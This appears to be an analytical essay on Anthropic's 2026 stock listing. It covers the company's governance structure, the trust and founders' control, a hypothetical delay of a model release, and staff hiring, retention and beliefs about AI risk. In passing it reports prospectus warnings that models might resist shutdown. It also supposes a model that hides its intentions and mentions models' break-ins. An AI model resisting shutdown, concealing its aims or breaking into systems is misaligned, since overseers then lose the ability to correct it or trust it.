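Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each in the largest stock market listing in history. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) adds that the company raised another $26 billion from a private sale. The banks running the listing then bought extra shares, which brought the total from the public sale to $93.5 billion.

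The shares began trading on Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan. Five days later the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Some reports around then put the company's value near $1 trillion, but that day's closing price implies about $1.5 trillion.

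Investors blamed the fall in Anthropic's share price on a wider drop in technology shares, doubts about spending on data centres and the number of shares on sale. They did not point to any safety decision, so the fall doesn't show how the market would react to one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that Anthropic was still worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year after the fall. Investors pay that much only if they expect sales to keep growing quickly, which makes the price sensitive to any delay.

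### Risk and mission in the prospectus

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the SpaceX filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to test and protect them properly.

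These warnings are unusual, but Anthropic gives up little by making them. Companies list risks partly because a shareholder who has read a warning will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. thezvi found the filing milder than Anthropic's other statements, with only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

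NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that hurt the value of their shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a broader warning that the company's decisions may conflict with investors' short, medium or long-term interests.

But thezvi reads the filing's central plan as recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had called his main worry in September. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves this, and will slow down only if the industry does. Amodei sounded firmer at the listing, where he promised to pace training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He set no test for that confidence, so the promise depends on his judgement and that of whoever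 can overrule him.

### What the law requires of directors

Directors of an ordinary company are expected to pursue its shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

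The law does not rank the three. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A court would therefore probably accept a board's decision either to delay a model for safety or to release it for revenue.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, the threshold is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds and many employees meet. A member of the public who fears an unsafe model cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

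### The trust and the founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make caution more likely by controlling who sits on the board. Anthropic designed it for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust would at first choose one of five directors and later a majority, and it receives advance notice of certain major decisions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

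The trust now chooses four of seven directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates its majority to April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties. For at least four months before the listing, the trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but did not.

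Anthropic divided the remaining powers among several classes of shares:

| Holder | What it controls | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (one Class T share) | Four of the seven directors | Manage the company or dismiss the chief executive directly |
| The founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors | Replace the trust's directors |
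| Public investors and others (Class A) | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Outvote the founders |
| Employees (Class E) | Votes on a few special matters | Use these shares in ordinary votes |
| Google, Amazon and some others (Class N) | A financial stake | Vote on general matters |

The seven founders each have one vote on how to use their 50.1% share, so any four can decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and The Straits Times. Issuing more stock to the public does not dilute that share. After it eventually expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

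Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Jesse Fried, a law professor whose work Fortune (2026) describes, saw this as a restraint on the trustees. NPR reports that ending the trust now requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Outside investors can no longer end it by themselves, and any one founder can block this. If all the founders agree, however, their own votes and their employees' may be enough to end it.

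### A three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes the best model on the market, finds signs that it hides its intentions, and considers holding it back for three months of tests. News of the delay would lower the share price. The same choice at OpenAI would fall to different people:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order the delay | The chief executive or a majority of the board | The chief executive or his delegate, the board, or the foundation's safety committee |
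| Who could block it | A majority of the board | The board, unless the safety committee had ordered it |
| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses four, the founders three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who could sue | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2% of the company; the attorneys general could enforce their agreements |

If Amodei wanted the delay, nobody outside the company could easily stop him. Public investors could not outvote the founders, and Google and Amazon could not vote on it. A fund could sue, but the directors would only need to show that they had considered the evidence and balanced the three interests. They could also point out that Anthropic had warned investors that this could happen.

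Anthropic could afford the delay too. Its sales grew by about 45% in the third quarter. If the delay prevented the new model from producing the same growth again, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion of sales in those three months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised more than $100 billion in November. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, and Anthropic would still have to pay its cloud bills.

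It would be harder to impose a delay on an unwilling chief executive. The trustees have no power over individual releases, but the four directors they choose could vote for the delay and dismiss Amodei if he resisted. This would require all four seats to be filled and all four directors to agree. The founders could respond by trying to end the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in such a case founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Employees own a lot of stock and would lose money from the delay, though some of them might be asking for it.

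OpenAI has clearer rules than Anthropic for this case. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the law scholar Kevin Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board. OpenAI also made its promises to two attorneys general, who can enforce them, while Anthropic has no known agreement like this.

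OpenAI's safeguards look weaker in one respect. The people who could halt a release have a reason to want it, because the foundation is a large shareholder and shares many directors with the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this by keeping the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Fried also warned that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

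Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that after OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. They wanted to hear that nobody would suddenly remove the chief executive. But anyone who relies on Anthropic's trust to stop a reckless chief executive needs such a removal to be possible.

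### Whether the trust has real power

Several people who have studied Anthropic or worked there doubt that its trust has much power. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) collects their comments to *The Verge*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the trustees had no authority over daily decisions and that he did not have "strong hopes" for the trust after the listing. A former employee did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power".

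Chaudhry's description is accurate, but trustees who can replace most of the board do not need to manage daily decisions. The better reason for doubt is that they have never publicly used this power against management. A seat also stayed empty for months, which suggests that they were in no hurry to secure their majority.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thought that the trust and the founders held power together and outsiders could only decide whether to trust them. She said the real limit on their good intentions would be "the fact that Anthropic needs money". Anthropic has raised over $200 billion and has not spent most of it, so it does not need more money for a three-month delay. But its sales must keep growing to pay for the computing it has already ordered, so Lipton's warning applies much more to a slowdown of several years, which is closer to what Amodei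 has asked the industry to consider.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to make AI companies compete on safety and remained "true to our vision". Amodei said on the day of the listing that the new money strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. Anthropic's founders cannot be outvoted, its directors may lawfully put safety first, and it has enough cash to wait, so its leaders could not say that shareholders had forced them to release a model they thought was dangerous.

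## Who works there: hiring, departures and beliefs

OpenAI's employees settled the fight over Sam Altman's firing in 2023 by threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could have similar influence over a decision to delay a model, so the company's caution depends partly on what they believe. Schneider's theory of attraction, selection and attrition predicts that a lab founded on safety concerns will gather people who worry about AI. But most of Anthropic's staff joined after it had become famous and valuable, when people had many other reasons to apply.

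### From seven people to 5,300

The last column of the table shows the largest share of the September 2026 workforce that could have joined by each date, calculated as if nobody had ever left.

| Date | Staff | Largest possible share of September 2026 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 7 founders | 0.1% |
| June 2021 | About 19 | 0.4% |
| Summer 2022 | About 50 | 1% |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | 18% |
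| Winter 2025–26 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 38% to 57% |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | 100% |

The figures for 2024 and September 2026 come from Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Press estimates for the winter of 2025–26 disagree. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, gave 3,000 employees in early December, but two months later Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, gave about 2,000. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic has tripled in size in a year. That implies about 1,800 people in autumn 2025, which fits the lower estimate better.

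At least 82% of the staff therefore joined in 2025 or later. If a fifth of the 940 people who worked there in 2024 have since left, the share is about 86%. Perhaps half joined after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company's workforce over a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If total headcount tripled that year, technical staff grew about 2.8-fold and everyone else about 3.4-fold.

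Anthropic recruits mostly from the same places as its main rival, OpenAI. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic's largest source of hires was Google, followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. Google and Meta were also OpenAI's top two sources. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) notes that Anthropic hired its chief technology officer from Stripe and its head of information security from Netflix. But a previous employer is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI risk. Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, for example, also once worked at Stripe.

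Anthropic could still be choosing the applicants from these companies who worry most about safety. According to its own study of its workforce, quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, managers increasingly assess applicants on "judgment and commitment". "Commitment" could mean commitment to safety or just willingness to work hard. Applicants also know that a safety-minded employer hopes to hear they care about safety, and they have more reason to say so now that a job there can make them rich.

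### Who stays and who moves

The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose database covers more than 650 million people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* report these figures. Fortune (2026) has newer figures from the talent-data company Zeki, which looked only at research and advanced-engineering staff.

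| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired between 2021 and early 2023, still there two years later (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired for each one lost, August 2025 (SignalFire) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 for all of Google | 2.07 |
| Research and advanced-engineering staff hired for each one lost, 2025 (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2, in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 |

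Only the first row measures retention directly, and it covers people who joined when Anthropic was tiny. If that group numbered 100, the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be two people. Google DeepMind kept nearly the same share of its staff, although it did not break away from another lab over safety. The gap with OpenAI is larger, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has retained the thousands of people it has hired since.

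A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast it grows. Suppose a lab with 100 researchers loses ten in a year. If it triples in size, it has hired 210 people, or 21 for each departure. If it grows by a fifth, it has hired 30, or three for each departure. These ratios are close to Zeki's for Anthropic and Meta, although the lab loses ten people in both cases. Anthropic at least doubled its staff in 2025, so much of its lead on this measure could come from rapid hiring.

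SignalFire also reported that an OpenAI engineer was eight times as likely to join Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to join OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11. But 王's *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？* describes the DeepMind figure as 11 people joining Anthropic for each one going the other way. If SignalFire counted people this way, the ratios partly reflect the size of each lab. Suppose OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic. If engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch, four would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. An eightfold flow would then mean that OpenAI's engineers were only twice as likely to switch.

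王 notes that SignalFire relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles, which people do not always keep up to date. Two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 had not changed their public profiles, according to TechRepublic.

### Safety, pay or success

Some people who moved to Anthropic gave safety as their reason. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities when he left. Nicholas Carlini, who came from Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's people cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him work on them. John Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but he soon left Anthropic for another start-up, Thinking Machines. All three are well-known researchers whose explanations attract attention, and most engineers never publish their reasons for moving.

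Money explains many moves equally well. In spring 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, so Anthropic's shares seemed to have more room to rise. Zuhayeer Musa, a co-founder of the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, suggested this as a reason to choose Anthropic. SignalFire said that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and Claude was popular with programmers. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University expected people to follow whichever lab had the best model at the time.

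Amodei argued in 2025 that the mission kept his staff loyal. Meta was offering some researchers enormous pay, which he refused to match. He said some of his employees would not even talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and that Zuckerberg was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". Refusing that money is better evidence of belief than choosing a job. However, Anthropic was worth about $170 billion that August and about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so employees who stayed for the mission have probably made a lot of money. They could not have been sure of that, but they could see the company was growing fast.

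By 2026 the two motives had become even harder to separate. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's spending at more than $322,000 per employee in one quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. The Week reports that nearly all of its employees are now millionaires. Some have pledged shares to charity, and thezvi explains that their special votes in the company depend almost entirely on those pledges. The pledges suggest that these employees want more than personal wealth. But people who plan to give shares away also want them to be worth a lot, so they still have a financial reason to favour growth.

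Departures will also be hard to interpret. Staff covered by the sale restrictions could transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and may transfer another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. If many researchers leave in 2027, some may do so because they are worried about safety and others because they can afford not to work.

### Evidence of what staff believe

There appears to be no public survey in which employees of several labs answered the same questions about AI risk. The nearest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that said industry and government might need the option of gaining more time to deal with new dangers. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the leaders who signed it included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Concern among lab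 leaders was therefore not confined to Anthropic.

The share of each lab's staff who signed would be more informative, but it would partly measure what employers permit. Suppose 40% of the staff at each of two labs are worried. At one, the chief executive signs first and half of the worried employees follow him, so 20% of the staff sign. At the other, the leaders discourage public statements and only a tenth of the worried employees sign, which is 4% of the staff. A chief executive's signature could also make the share too high, since some employees will sign to please him.

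Jacob Coxon, who trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, offers the most direct comparison. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reprints the posts in which he announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks to civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them well, but had joined a race to get there first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. His account supports the idea that the two labs attract people with different beliefs, but it is one person's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

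### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures sounded calmer in public than in private.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared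 what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Anthropic employees' stock did not start to vest until they had worked there for six months. Coxon left before then and gave his up, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he trained models and did not oversee safety decisions, so he might not have known about every compromise.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that two current employees replied in agreement.

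Officially, Anthropic was more guarded. It did not immediately respond to AP, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Later that month, a spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. According to AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), both labs saw the post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders shortly before selling shares.

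Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed the July statement. Their proposals overlapped, since Coxon was hopeful about agreements between American labs on the pace of development. They disagreed about what a worried researcher should do before such an agreement exists. Amodei thinks it is better to stay at the frontier, while Coxon found that argument too weak to justify keeping his job.

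### The break with former allies

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy experts who try to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Nolan reports that some prominent figures in AI safety turned against the company before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

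Adler was describing the views of people he knows, which may not be typical of the field. Those views are also compatible with Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, because someone who expects the first lab that builds superintelligence to cause a disaster will worry most about whichever lab is ahead.

More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the criticism by defending the race to the top.

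The disagreement had been growing for at least a year. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate between two safety commentators in October 2025. Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but argued that their work made it look acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI. Rob Miles thought the company was well placed to work on safety, though he would have preferred that nobody build superintelligence.

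Relations worsened in autumn 2026 over a leaked draft of a federal AI law, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and critics thought it made it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was only a starting point and would let officials ask a court to block such a model. He also promised clearer protection for some state powers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because Anthropic had long said it would accept an override of state law only in return for a very strong federal standard.

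Nathan Calvin of Encode also complained about Anthropic's conduct, including a letter telling Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. Thezvi reports that Amodei replied in detail and listed costly choices, including refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

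On 18 November the Center for AI Safety said in a statement, *MisAnthropic*, that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, its supporters included two Nobel laureates and both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. They also included a co-founder of xAI, a company that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has advised. The criticism therefore came partly from people with ties to a competitor, not only from Anthropic's old friends.

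### Diluted or still different

Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety culture as it grew. The headcount makes this plausible, but whether a culture changes depends on who has influence as well as on whether newcomers outnumber the founders' generation. A new salesperson has little say over when a model is ready, while the seven founders still control half of the ordinary votes and researchers such as Hubinger lead the work on alignment.

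Open dissent is some evidence that the culture has survived, since Hubinger probably would not have spoken publicly if his employer punished frankness. Still, only a handful of people out of more than 5,000 spoke up. OpenAI also has vocal dissenters, and their objections stopped Brockman's second political donation. The September protests at Anthropic have had no comparable result that outsiders can see.

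Coxon's account suggests that concern about AI has lasted at Anthropic without making the company slow down. That is possible because the staff also believe their rivals would be worse. One former employee told the *Washington Post*, as quoted in The Week, that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this belief counts as enmity, which leads teams to cut safety. Anthropic may therefore keep its distinctive beliefs by attracting people who fear AI and distrust other labs, and race harder because of those beliefs.
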